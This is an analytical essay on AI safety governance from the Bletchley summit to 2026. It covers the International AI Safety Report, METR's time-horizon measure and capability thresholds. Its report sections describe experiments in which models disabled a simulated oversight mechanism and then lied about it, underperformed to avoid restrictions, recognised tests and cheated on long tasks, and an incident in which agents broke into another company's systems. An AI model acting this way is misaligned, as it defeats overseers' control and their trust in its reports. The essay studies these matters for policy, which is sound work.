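Governments at first kept working on AI safety after Bletchley. At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers, including the Chinese company Zhipu, promised to publish plans for keeping the risks of their most advanced systems tolerable. Nine months later, the third summit, in Paris, was renamed the AI Action Summit and its subject changed to investment. If argument had been what moved governments, they should have become more worried over this period, because models kept improving and nobody refuted the case for concern.

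Vice President JD Vance told the delegates in Paris that restricting AI now would "unfairly benefit incumbents" and paralyse one of the most promising technologies in generations. Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher quoted in *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*, thought Vance was partly reacting to the idea that making AI safer meant shutting it down. Kapoor blamed a shift from evidence-based safety towards speculation, but also warned that companies would take more risks if governments rejected safety outright. About sixty countries, including China, signed the summit's statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain did not.

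The United States changed its position because of an election. Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on his first day back in office, three weeks before the summit. The new administration changed course because it had different allies and wanted to beat China, not because it had examined the network's evidence and rejected it. This is what one would expect from Haas's own caveat about power, since the network's best contacts in Washington had been in the administration that lost the election.

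An election is a weaker explanation for Britain's turn, because the party that won had promised to be stricter. In opposition, Labour's technology spokesman Peter Kyle had mocked Sunak as an "inaction man" for refusing to impose binding rules on AI companies. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised such rules for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In office, Kyle said that these companies were outspending the British state on innovation and recommended "a sense of humility" in dealing with them. No bill followed. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that ministers feared losing American investment, which seems right. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) credits Britain with starting the summit process and describes its later policy as a sharp turn. In February 2025, days after the Paris summit, the government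 renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute but kept its testers and most of its work.

India hosted the fourth summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. Its three themes were people, planet and progress, and only one of its seven working groups focused on safety. In this case, the host's interests are enough to explain the agenda. India has a vast number of potential users and few frontier developers, so it understandably wanted to discuss who gets access to the technology. The American delegation, led by the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, rejected global governance of AI altogether at the summit.

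The network lost its influence over the summits within two years of Bletchley, but the testing institutes and the scientific report that the first summit had produced continued with many of the same people. Haas predicted that ideas would survive in this way once people were employed to work on them.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, meaning the use of AI systems to build better AI systems. This accelerating process had been the other main strand of the existential-risk argument. *Pacing the Frontier* asked for less than the 2023 open letter, which had called for companies to stop within weeks, with no means of checking whether they had. It asked governments only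 to create the means of slowing down.

The signatories' authority also differed. Most of the 2023 signatories were outside the companies concerned, whereas the employees who signed in 2026 could see the systems they were describing. These employees also had some of the leverage that Belfield found among the Google staff who opposed military work, since companies still depend on them.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he proposed a law that would require frontier developers to carry out risk assessments and undergo outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and allow governments to block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. The waiting period is the most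 original part of the proposal. It follows from the causal belief that each generation of AI helps to build its successor, which means people need time to find out whether the latest one is safe before it is used that way.

Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had backed the September call, and that Sacks dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that established firms design to keep out competitors. The suspicion is reasonable, because a leading developer can afford evaluators more easily than a new one, and a compulsory delay would also bind Anthropic's rivals. Still, the delay would apply to companies that have a much stronger model to use, and for now those are the leading developers.

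On 30 November British Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of it. Control was the main point of his speech, whereas at Bletchley it had been one clause among many. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office says that Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

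Events explain the timing of this revival better than political change or new arguments do. AI systems were doing a growing share of the companies' own research, and in July, shortly before the employees' letter, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers during a test. The letter had more than a thousand signatures and was probably in preparation before the break-in, but the break-in made the letter easier for others to believe. The administration in Washington was the same as during the Paris and Delhi summits, and its AI adviser's position had not softened. The argument was not new either, since Bostrom had discussed self-improving AI in 2014.

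The older argument did shape what people asked for after events alarmed them. Amodei and Burnham proposed outside testing, evaluators and human control, which safety researchers had recommended since before Bletchley. An official frightened by an AI break-in could instead have proposed harsher penalties for hacking or a ban on certain uses. It is still unclear whether governments will adopt the researchers' remedies. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Principles that cover the leading developers will need the consent of the American government, which told the Delhi summit that it rejected global governance of AI.

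## The International AI Safety Report

The governments that met at Bletchley agreed that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, but they had no common account of the evidence. They commissioned one at the summit, and Britain, as host, asked Yoshua Bengio to chair the work. Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for research on neural networks, and now also co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI. His team has produced an interim report, two full editions and two short updates, which together make up the International AI Safety Report.

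The UK government said that the IPCC's practice helped inspire the project's guiding principles. Like the IPCC, Bengio's team summarises existing research and recommends no policies. But the project omits the IPCC's most distinctive step, which is requiring governments to approve the text.

### Who controls the text

The February 2024 rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) give the chair the final decision on the report's scope, writers, and content, including its wording. The chair also appoints the senior advisers, prominent researchers who guide the writers.

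A team of more than 30 people wrote the drafts for the 2026 edition, and specialists outside the team commented on early versions. A combined draft then went to the senior advisers, to companies and civil society organisations, and to the Expert Advisory Panel, whose members are nominated by governments. The writers had to consider all these comments but incorporated them only "where appropriate", whereas IPCC authors must address every comment.

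The panel has a seat for each country invited to Bletchley, and for the EU, the OECD and the UN. Governments can nominate whomever they like. Canada sent its chief science adviser, China a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Japan an executive from Sony, and the United States an official from the Department of Commerce. The panel meets at least twice for each report. The UK government said in its July 2025 notice on the panel that members will promote the findings in their own countries. Since October 2025, the publications have included a statement that the panel "provided technical feedback only" and endorses no particular policy. This makes it easier for governments to take part, but also to ignore the result.

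The secretariat sits mainly in the UK AI Security Institute, with a few staff at Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal. It helps recruit writers, collects the panel's comments, coordinates the resulting edits and advises on making the text useful to officials. The UK government (2025) agreed with the participating countries to provide the secretariat until they find it a long-term international home, and it was still doing so for the 2026 edition. Bengio writes that Britain accepted the scientists' complete independence. Even so, the arrangement is a little awkward, because the institute also tests AI models and the report uses its results as evidence.

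If panel members disagree, the chair and secretariat look for consensus, and if they can't find it, the chair decides. Members who remain unhappy with the near-final draft can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. The interim report's section on differing views contains only one member's objections, those of Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee. He thought the tone was so negative that policymakers might conclude the outlook was bleak whatever they did. He also asked for more on AI's effects on society and called the lack of attention to human rights assessments a significant omission.

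A government that disagrees with something Bengio has written can only record an objection or leave. The tables of contents of the two full editions list no section on differing views. Perhaps the later drafts satisfied everyone, or perhaps members saw little point in recording their objections in an appendix.

### Five publications in twenty-one months

Bengio's interim report, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), came out in May, six months after the Bletchley summit, and had 75 contributors. Bengio took no input from companies, to avoid conflicts of interest, but this also excluded people who do much of the research on AI risk. He invited them to submit evidence for the next version.

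The number of contributors had grown to 96 by the first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025). The reviewers now included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese developer Zhipu. The report marked with an asterisk each reference published by an AI company, and each preprint with at least half its authors at such companies, so that readers could be more sceptical of them. Its nearly 300 pages covered almost everything people worry about in general-purpose AI, including scams, bias, privacy, copyright, energy use, lost jobs, biological weapons and loss of control.

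The report was out of date before it was published, because the team stopped writing on 5 December 2024 and later that month OpenAI announced results for a new model, o3, that far exceeded earlier scores in mathematics, programming and abstract reasoning. Bengio added a note admitting that one of these results was a breakthrough he had until recently thought out of reach. He asked readers to remember that AI had gained capabilities since the team assessed the risks.

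The team published shorter updates between editions. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) explained in the first, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, that a single yearly publication could not keep pace with the field. In about a year, the best systems had gone from completing software tasks that would take a person 18 minutes to completing ones that would take over two hours, with a 50% success rate in both cases. A second update, on safeguards and risk management, followed in November.

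The second full edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), appeared in February 2026 with over 100 contributors and nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. It is narrower than the first, concentrating on "emerging risks" from the most capable systems and no longer assessing bias, environmental damage, privacy or copyright. It adds sections on human autonomy and on how societies can withstand AI accidents, along with four OECD scenarios for AI progress up to 2030.

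### Loss of control in three versions

Loss of control is a useful risk to compare across editions because the 2025 International AI Safety Report described its probability as particularly contested. The table shows how the wording changed.

| | Interim, May 2024 | First edition, January 2025 | Second edition, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it means | society cannot "meaningfully constrain" some AI agents | "no clear path to regaining control" | regaining control is "extremely costly or impossible" |
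| Worst outcome | catastrophic harm, as a hypothetical | human extinction, which some experts find credible | the same |
| Existing systems | "no significant loss of control risk" | lack the necessary capabilities | "early signs of relevant capabilities", at too low a level |
| Expert opinion | implausible, likely, or a "low-likelihood" risk worth considering | implausible, likely, or a "modest-likelihood" risk worth attention | implausible, or likely enough to merit attention |
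| What it would take | a mix of technical and social factors | dangerous capabilities and their use | capabilities, a tendency to use them, and a setting that allows it |

In 2024 the case relied heavily on mathematical work showing that many idealised agents, given a random goal and enough ability to plan, would resist human interference. The report noted that developers do not choose goals at random, so the result might not apply to real systems.

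The January 2025 edition repeated this argument with further caveats and added some test results. Before releasing its o1 model, OpenAI commissioned an outside evaluation, which found that o1 had the basic abilities needed for simple "scheming", meaning pursuing a goal by evading oversight. The edition also explained how a system might learn to behave well only under observation. A dog that is told off for jumping on the sofa may learn to stay off it only while its owner is at home. In theory, an AI system that can tell when people are checking its work could learn the same lesson in training, but the writers had little evidence of how likely this was.

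The 2026 International AI Safety Report cited further evidence from the year since the previous report. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then gave false accounts of what they had done. In other experiments, models did worse on tests of their abilities after being told that high scores would lead to restrictions. OpenAI's o3 wrote, in the reasoning it produces before answering, that a task might be a test. The report stressed that these results came from laboratories, and that the models usually failed in basic ways or got caught. It also judged that AI agents could not yet work alone for long enough to escape human control.

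That last judgement was soon out of date. The edition covers evidence published before December 2025, and OpenAI's agents broke into real computers in July 2026. This was not loss of control as the report defines it.

Bengio signed the 2023 statement on extinction and has the final say over the report's text, and in one place the wording moved towards his own view without any obvious new evidence. The interim report noted that the extinction statement did not explicitly refer to loss of control, but the January 2025 edition listed loss of control among the concerns that had led people to sign it. The report also does not explain why a "low-likelihood" risk became a "modest-likelihood" one. The 2026 summary makes the disagreement look simpler by merging two of the three camps, which puts people who expect a disaster in the same group as people who only want insurance against one.

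Most of the other changes reflect experimental results, as one would expect from a careful chair, whatever the chair's own views. All three versions report that some experts find loss-of-control scenarios implausible. None of the chapters on the subject gives the number of experts who hold each view, so a minister cannot tell whether the sceptics are half the field or only a few people.

### The evidence dilemma

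The January 2025 edition described an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If a government acts before it has good evidence of a risk, its measures may turn out to be useless or unnecessary. If it waits for proof, the harm may come first, or it may be too late for any measure to work. The main purpose of the 2026 edition is to help policymakers with this dilemma.

Developers faced a version of the dilemma in 2025. As Bengio, Clare and colleagues describe in their first update, Anthropic could not determine whether its Claude 4 Opus model had crossed the capability threshold for extra protections against help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Because it could not rule this out, it released the model with the protections. OpenAI did much the same with GPT-5.

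The January 2025 International AI Safety Report described two ways of easing the dilemma. A government or company can decide in advance that a particular test result will trigger a particular safeguard, so that nobody has to argue about the response once the result arrives. Alternatively, developers can be required to provide evidence of safety before they release a model. Both approaches depend on reliable tests. By 2026, models were regularly recognising tests and finding loopholes in them, so Bengio and colleagues warned that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Waiting longer might therefore produce more evidence of no better quality.

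The idea describes the problem well but offers little guidance. Because the writers are not allowed to recommend policies, they do not say which mistake is worse, so ministers who want to regulate and ministers who want to wait can both quote them. The writers come closest to taking sides on loss of control. Bengio and his colleagues say in the first edition that if progress is extremely fast and models often hide their real tendencies, waiting until the risk is clear might not leave enough time to prepare. They also tell policymakers to consider the cost of preparing for something that may never happen.

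### The United States drops out

Saif Khan, a US Commerce Department official, was on the panel for the interim report and the first full edition. That edition came out nine days after President Trump took office, but the team had finished writing it under President Biden. The 2026 edition's list of nominating countries and organisations includes China and the EU but not the United States.

Bengio confirmed that the United States had declined to back the 2026 edition, although it had given feedback on earlier drafts. He said that "the greater the consensus around the world, the better". The Commerce Department did not respond to a request for comment, and American officials have not publicly explained whether they objected to the findings or to joining another international project. An objection to joining seems more likely, because the administration had left the World Health Organization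 the month before, and later in February its delegation in Delhi rejected global governance of AI altogether.

The withdrawal had little effect on the report's science. Researchers at Stanford, MIT and Carnegie Mellon helped write the 2026 edition, and the leading American developers reviewed it, including OpenAI, which was not listed as a reviewer a year earlier. The report mainly lost an official in Washington whose job included promoting its findings. That is a serious loss because the report is meant to inform governments, and most of the developers it covers are American.

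The episode also shows a weakness in the rules, which allow a panel member to record an objection to a passage but do not require a government that leaves to say what it objected to. Under the IPCC's procedure, the American delegation would have had to challenge particular sentences in front of the other governments. The delegation might have weakened the text, but readers would have known more about its reasons.

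### Dividing the work with the United Nations

In August 2024, researchers convened by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argued in the paper *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* that no single body could lead the world to scientific agreement on AI. The UN has legitimacy because every country belongs to it, but its members would want a say in the findings, and agreement among them takes time. Independent scientists can work faster and in more technical detail, but countries that had no part in choosing them have less reason to trust them.

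The paper therefore proposed two assessments. The UN would lead a broad one on AI's opportunities and risks, open to all its members. Independent scientists would continue to produce a narrower annual report on advanced AI, building on Bengio's, and the two groups would coordinate. The paper also considered permanent hosts for the narrower report and found none ideal.

Something close to this division now exists, though the report has not found a new host. The UN has its own panel, and Bengio and colleagues say they narrowed the 2026 edition partly to complement it. They attribute the change to extensive consultation and do not credit the paper. One of the paper's lead authors, Claire Dennis, was working in the report's secretariat by January 2025, so the idea could easily have reached the team. But with the UN already planning a broad assessment, the team might have narrowed its own report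 anyway.

### Criticism of the scope and the authors

The narrower scope goes against what Seoighe asked for in 2024. It also weakens the best answer to the AI ethics community's complaint that present harms are neglected. In 2025 Bengio could point to a long chapter on bias, but now he has to point to the UN panel, which is a reasonable reply if the panel covers the subject well.

The Dutch researcher Roel Dobbe raised a different objection in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025). Dobbe found the first edition informative about the weaknesses of current methods but too focused on technical ways to reduce risk. Engineers who study accidents treat safety as a property of a whole system, including its operators, managers and regulators. They distinguish it from reliability, which means a component does what its designers intended. For example, an AI tool might sort patients exactly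 as specified and still cause deaths if the hospital has dismissed the nurses who used to notice unusual cases.

The team seems to have acted on this feedback. The 2025 chapter "Technical approaches to risk management" became "Risk management" in 2026, with sections on institutional problems and society's ability to absorb accidents. The analysis of loss of control gained a part on where and how people deploy AI systems. The acknowledgements list Dobbe among the informal reviewers.

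Bengio's own position is harder to defend. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with him, has called the idea that AI threatens humanity "complete B.S.", and many computer scientists would not choose either man as a neutral judge of the question. In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit that tries to build safer AI, with money from donors including the Future of Life Institute. Several of the 2026 writers work for organisations in the AI safety community, such as Apollo Research and the Centre for the Governance of AI. Bengio is the report's only chair and chooses its writers, whereas he was a co-chair at the UN when Salvaggio complained about his influence there.

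The list of contributors is the best reply. Sayash Kapoor, who complained that AI safety had shifted towards speculation, helped to write both full editions, and his Princeton colleague Arvind Narayanan, also a prominent sceptic, has been a senior adviser throughout. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who co-wrote one of the studies of the divide between safety and ethics research, joined the writers for 2026. Deborah Raji, known for auditing facial recognition systems for bias, helped to write the first two versions but is not listed in the third. The sceptics' involvement makes it unlikely that the text badly misrepresents their views, but it does not show that the chair gave those views the right weight.

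### Citations and decisions

Haas's test for influence is whether the experts' advice ruled out any options. Because the International AI Safety Report is not allowed to make recommendations, it rules out very few, so any influence is more likely to appear in the terms governments use and the risks they list. A government can mention the report without being influenced by it. For example, the Australian Government's *International AI safety report 2025* (2025) is a web page that introduces the first edition and names the Australians who contributed. It is evidence that the government circulated the findings, but not that it did anything differently because of them.

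Summit texts are only slightly better evidence of the report's influence. Days after the interim report came out, ministers in Seoul recognised that AI systems could pose severe risks if they evaded human oversight or copied themselves without permission. The interim report discusses both possibilities, but so did earlier work by AI safety researchers, and diplomats seldom draft such a statement in a few days.

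The chain of citations is clearer in California. In June 2025, a working group set up by the governor published a report on frontier AI policy. The report used Bengio's division of risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Legislators cited the working group when they passed a law on frontier developers that September. The law's main duties, such as publishing safety plans and reporting serious incidents, do not follow from that classification, and California had been debating similar rules since before the first edition of the International AI Safety Report.

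The case that the report influenced policy is strongest in the EU. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, finished in July 2025, explains how developers can comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter must assess their most capable models for four specified risks, including loss of control. Bengio chaired one of the groups that drafted the code, and Daniel Privitera, the lead writer of the report's first edition, was a vice-chair. Marietje Schaake, a senior adviser to the report, chaired another group, and Nuria Oliver, Spain's nominee to the report's panel, co-chaired a third.

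But the AI Act already mentioned problems of control, in words close to those of the Bletchley declaration, and negotiators had settled that text before the interim report existed. The drafters of the code would probably have included loss of control without Bengio's report. The report may have given them a detailed, recent summary of the evidence and a group of people used to writing about it together. The report's influence is hard to separate from that of the people who wrote it, because the European Commission appointed them for expertise they would have had anyway.

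Britain is the least encouraging case, because no government has been closer to the report, yet Labour has still not passed the law it promised on the most powerful models. In a foreword to the first edition, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, and his French counterpart promised "no adoption of this technology without safety". The British government still provides the secretariat, and a British minister also wrote a foreword to the second edition.

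## Evaluators in companies and government institutes

Bengio's team can only summarise tests that somebody has run. A fairly small group of specialists runs most tests for dangerous abilities, and these evaluators largely decide what counts as evidence. Some work for AI developers, some for governments' AI safety institutes, and others for independent groups such as METR and Apollo Research. METR, an American non-profit, studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. Apollo Research, founded in London, tests whether models deceive the people supervising them.

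Evaluators' basic method is the capability evaluation, a test of what an AI system can do, especially whether it could help cause serious harm. To learn whether a model could help a hacker, for example, an evaluator might give it a practice server with a known weakness and record whether it breaks in. Evaluators believe the danger depends heavily on what a model can do, so people who measure its abilities early enough can prepare. They accept measured results as evidence and distrust claims that are only plausible. They therefore fit Haas's definition better than the wider AI safety community, whose weak point was its standard of evidence.

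### Former colleagues

Many evaluators have worked together before. Beth Barnes left OpenAI and started an evaluation team at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano, another former OpenAI researcher. The team became METR in 2023, and Christiano became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. The British institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, worked on governance at OpenAI.

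People also move from testing organizations to the companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, later joined Anthropic. METR's best-known paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), lists co-author Daniel Ziegler as an Anthropic employee who did the work at METR. Ajeya Cotra, who used to work at Open Philanthropy, the AI safety community's largest funder, is now on METR's technical staff.

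Staff moves between companies, non-profits and government institutes help explain why these organizations can agree quickly on how to run a test. Cross associates influential networks with frequent informal contact and similar training, among other features. Someone who has trained models at OpenAI also knows where to look for problems, but may be judging old friends or a future employer.

METR tries to limit such conflicts. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, but it accepts "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the companies' models. The UK AI Security Institute is among its funders, and a small part of its income comes from advising the European AI Office on how to assess loss of control. The Office enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models. METR therefore has financial ties to two of the public bodies that rely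 on its methods.

### Thresholds from company policy to law

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer or government says extra safeguards are required. Thresholds are politically attractive because people can agree on one without agreeing on whether models will ever reach it. For example, someone who doubts that a model will ever help a beginner make a virus gives up little by promising strict precautions if one does.

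METR prototyped this approach, and Anthropic published the first company version in September 2023. Anthropic borrowed the idea of numbered safety levels from laboratories that handle dangerous germs. If a model raised the risk of a catastrophic attack substantially more than a search engine or textbook would, Anthropic would have to protect the model better against theft and misuse. If it could not do so in time, it would pause training. Five weeks later, just before the Bletchley summit, the British government listed "responsible capability scaling" first among the practices it suggested to developers. OpenAI adopted a similar policy that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.

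At the Seoul summit, also in May 2024, sixteen developers made an international commitment to a practice that three companies had already adopted. They promised to publish the thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Governments at the summit said they would work on shared thresholds in time for the next one, in Paris, but did not produce any. The EU's code of practice and a Californian law, SB 53, gave the idea of risk thresholds legal force in 2025.

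| | Who sets the threshold | What the developer must do | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company policies, 2023–24 | the company | apply the safeguards it has listed, or hold the model back | none |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | the company, with outside advice where appropriate | publish thresholds and stay below them | none |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | the company, under the AI Office's supervision | define measurable levels of risk based on capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached | signing is voluntary, but breaking the underlying AI Act can bring fines |
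| California's SB 53, 2025 | the company | publish its thresholds and follow its own safety framework | up to $1 million per violation |

The evaluators' influence on the form of these rules is about as clear as Article 36's influence on the phrase "meaningful human control". A known group worked out the idea, the first company published it on a known date, and two legislatures' rules contained it less than three years later. It helped that the largest developers already had such policies and could comply at little cost. To some extent, California told companies to keep doing what they were already doing, but before SB 53 a company that broke its own policy risked only embarrassment.

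No government has set the capability threshold itself. SB 53 defines the catastrophe it is meant to prevent, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, but leaves each company to decide how capable a model must be before it could contribute to one. The United Nations panel reported in July 2026 that leading developers had begun to restrict models that exceeded their thresholds, so the policies affect releases. It added that developers still define the thresholds themselves, without standard tests or outside verification.

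A company that sets its own threshold can also change it. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes a clause that lets Anthropic lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a threshold without them. In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its original promise to stop training whenever it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. It argued that stopping would not make anyone safer if competitors carried on. SB 53 requires a developer to publish and justify such a change within 30 days, but the state cannot reject it.

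Mengesha mainly objects that the policies concentrate on preventing harm and neglect what happens when prevention fails. They also treat each hazard separately. For example, none has a trigger for a cyberattack that disables the safety systems of a biological laboratory. Mengesha proposes that developers, cloud providers and governments file their planned responses to such scenarios in a public registry, so that they can compare them before an emergency.

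### How METR measures a time horizon

A threshold needs a measurement, but most AI tests produce scores that mean little to outsiders. A minister who hears that a model scored 88% on a mathematics benchmark would not know whether to worry. METR instead expressed ability in human working time. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time skilled people need for the task.

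Kwa and colleagues collected 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest take a person a second or two. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and one eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. Skilled professionals made more than 800 timed attempts. For each task, METR used the geometric mean of the successful times, which keeps one very slow person from distorting the result. If three people need 40, 60 and 90 minutes, the geometric mean is the cube root of 40 × 60 × 90, which is 60 minutes.

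Each AI model then tried each task about eight times. METR fitted a curve through the results:

*p* = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a human, *h* is the model's time horizon, and β describes how steeply *p* falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and *p* is 50%.

Suppose the best fit for an imaginary model is a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 0.6, using logarithms to base 2. A 30-minute task is half as long as the horizon, so the difference between the logarithms is 1, and σ(0.6) is about 65%. The same sum for other tasks gives:

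| Human time for the task | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 65% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 35% |
| 4 hours | 23% |

This model has a 50% horizon of one hour but an 80% horizon of 12 minutes. The real models METR tested had a similar gap, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. A model that, according to a headline, "can do an hour of work" therefore fails at hour-long tasks half the time. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) offers the simple explanation that an agent may have a roughly constant chance of going wrong in each minute of a task. If so, a model with a 50% horizon of one hour would have a 99% horizon of less than a minute.

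Kwa and colleagues then plotted the horizons of leading models against their release dates. The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in 2025. On average it doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a plausible range of 166 to 240 days.

METR acknowledges that the trend is more reliable than any single model's time horizon. The human times depend on who is being timed. When METR timed some repairs to its own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and the AI agents' results matched the contractors' times better. Models also did worse on messier tasks, where nobody tells them whether they are on the right track. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, re-analysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found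 that tasks of 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They do not reject the measure, but they recommend publishing diagnostic charts with it.

### From METR's chart to the United Nations

The UN panel's July 2026 report says "one study" found that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete was doubling "every four to seven months". The summary does not name the study, but the measure and the seven-month figure are METR's. The four-month figure reflects faster recent progress. Kwa and colleagues had already suspected an acceleration, because the doubling time was 143 days for models from 2024 alone. In January 2026 METR enlarged its set of tasks and estimated the doubling time since 2023 at about 130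 days, a little over four months.

The number probably reached the panel through Bengio's report, which had used METR's horizons in its October 2025 update. The two assessments have overlapping leadership, so they tend to know the same literature. They also had few alternatives, since hardly anyone else had measured the same thing over so many years. The chart, produced by one non-profit, was informing all 193 UN member states within sixteen months.

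The panel kept some of METR's caveats. It referred to "certain" software tasks and wrote that, if the rate continued, agents would soon complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks. But it left out the 50% success rate in that passage, so a reader could easily think a company can rely on the figure.

The date in the forecast was also too late. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, agents were already completing such projects when the results were easy to check, as in rewriting an existing program or finding security flaws, but they were much weaker at strategic judgment. METR also found that the agent had cheated in some apparently successful runs on long tasks, which is a serious problem for a measure that depends on counting successes.

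### Ten governments test together

Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit. By August 2024, according to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), Japan, Singapore and Canada also had institutes, and the EU's AI Office did similar work. Nine countries and the EU launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024.

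Its first joint test, which the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran for the launch, examined Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Anyone can download this model, so the institutes did not need Meta's cooperation. They tested its academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and whether it invented facts when summarising a text. The exercise was a rehearsal, meant mainly to find out whether institutes in different countries could run the same test and compare the results.

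The second exercise, led by Singapore and Japan and published in 2025, tested whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages, a question that American companies had reason to neglect. Teams translated more than 6,000 prompts and tried two downloadable models, one from Mistral and one from Google, in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. The AI model that graded the answers was also less reliable in some languages than in others, so a country that relied on automatic grading might not notice that its citizens were less well protected.

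The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on hacking. The participants said their aim was to study how to run such tests, not to compare models. An agent may succeed or fail depending on how many attempts it gets, which tools it has and when the tester stops it, so two institutes can get different results from the same agent on the same task. Institutes would need to agree on these details before they could issue a credible joint warning.

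Tests of unreleased models have mostly been bilateral. In late 2024 the American and British institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. The American institute found that publicly known jailbreaks defeated the model's safeguards in most cases. The model was already on sale when the institutes published this finding. They had no power to delay the release, and Anthropic had given them access voluntarily.

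The network's name changed with American politics. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, four months after Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It kept its ten members (Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States), and Britain took over as coordinator. It now mainly compares methods and seeks agreement on good practice in testing.

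The new name is dull, probably on purpose. An American official who could not defend an international safety body in Washington can defend one that improves measurement. The drawback is that measurement does not commit anyone to act on the result.

China is not a member of the network. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* anticipated this difficulty when it compared three possible groups for setting standards. A group of like-minded countries would be quick and expert but have little legitimacy elsewhere. Adding China would increase the group's legitimacy but slow it down. A group open to all countries would have the most legitimacy but would be slow and short of expertise. The network is close to the first option.

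### Who supplies the evidence

AI evaluators depend on the companies that develop the models. They have to ask the developer for access to an unreleased model, and the developer also knows what went into the training data and often designed the leading tests. OpenAI, for example, chose what to provide to the outside evaluators of o3. In answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), it said that the American and British institutes, METR, Apollo Research and the firm Pattern Labs had all helped to check the model, and that it had given outside assessors early versions of it.

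The imbalance extends to research as a whole. The UN panel reports that companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson found in *Science* in 2023 that about 70% of new AI PhDs in North America were going into industry by 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Universities therefore have fewer people who could challenge a company's results, and they seldom have the computing power to reproduce them.

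Companies also influence which questions researchers ask. In 2025 Ilan Strauss and colleagues examined 1,178 papers on the safety and reliability of generative AI from five leading companies and six American universities. Corporate research increasingly focused on aligning and testing models before release, while attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias, had declined. This pattern can arise without anyone suppressing findings, because developers naturally study what they can fix before launch. Evidence on other problems stays thin, so officials who ask which risks are best supported will hear mostly about the ones that companies study.

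The capability threshold has a similar bias, because it leaves out how institutions use a model, which is the AI ethics community's main concern.

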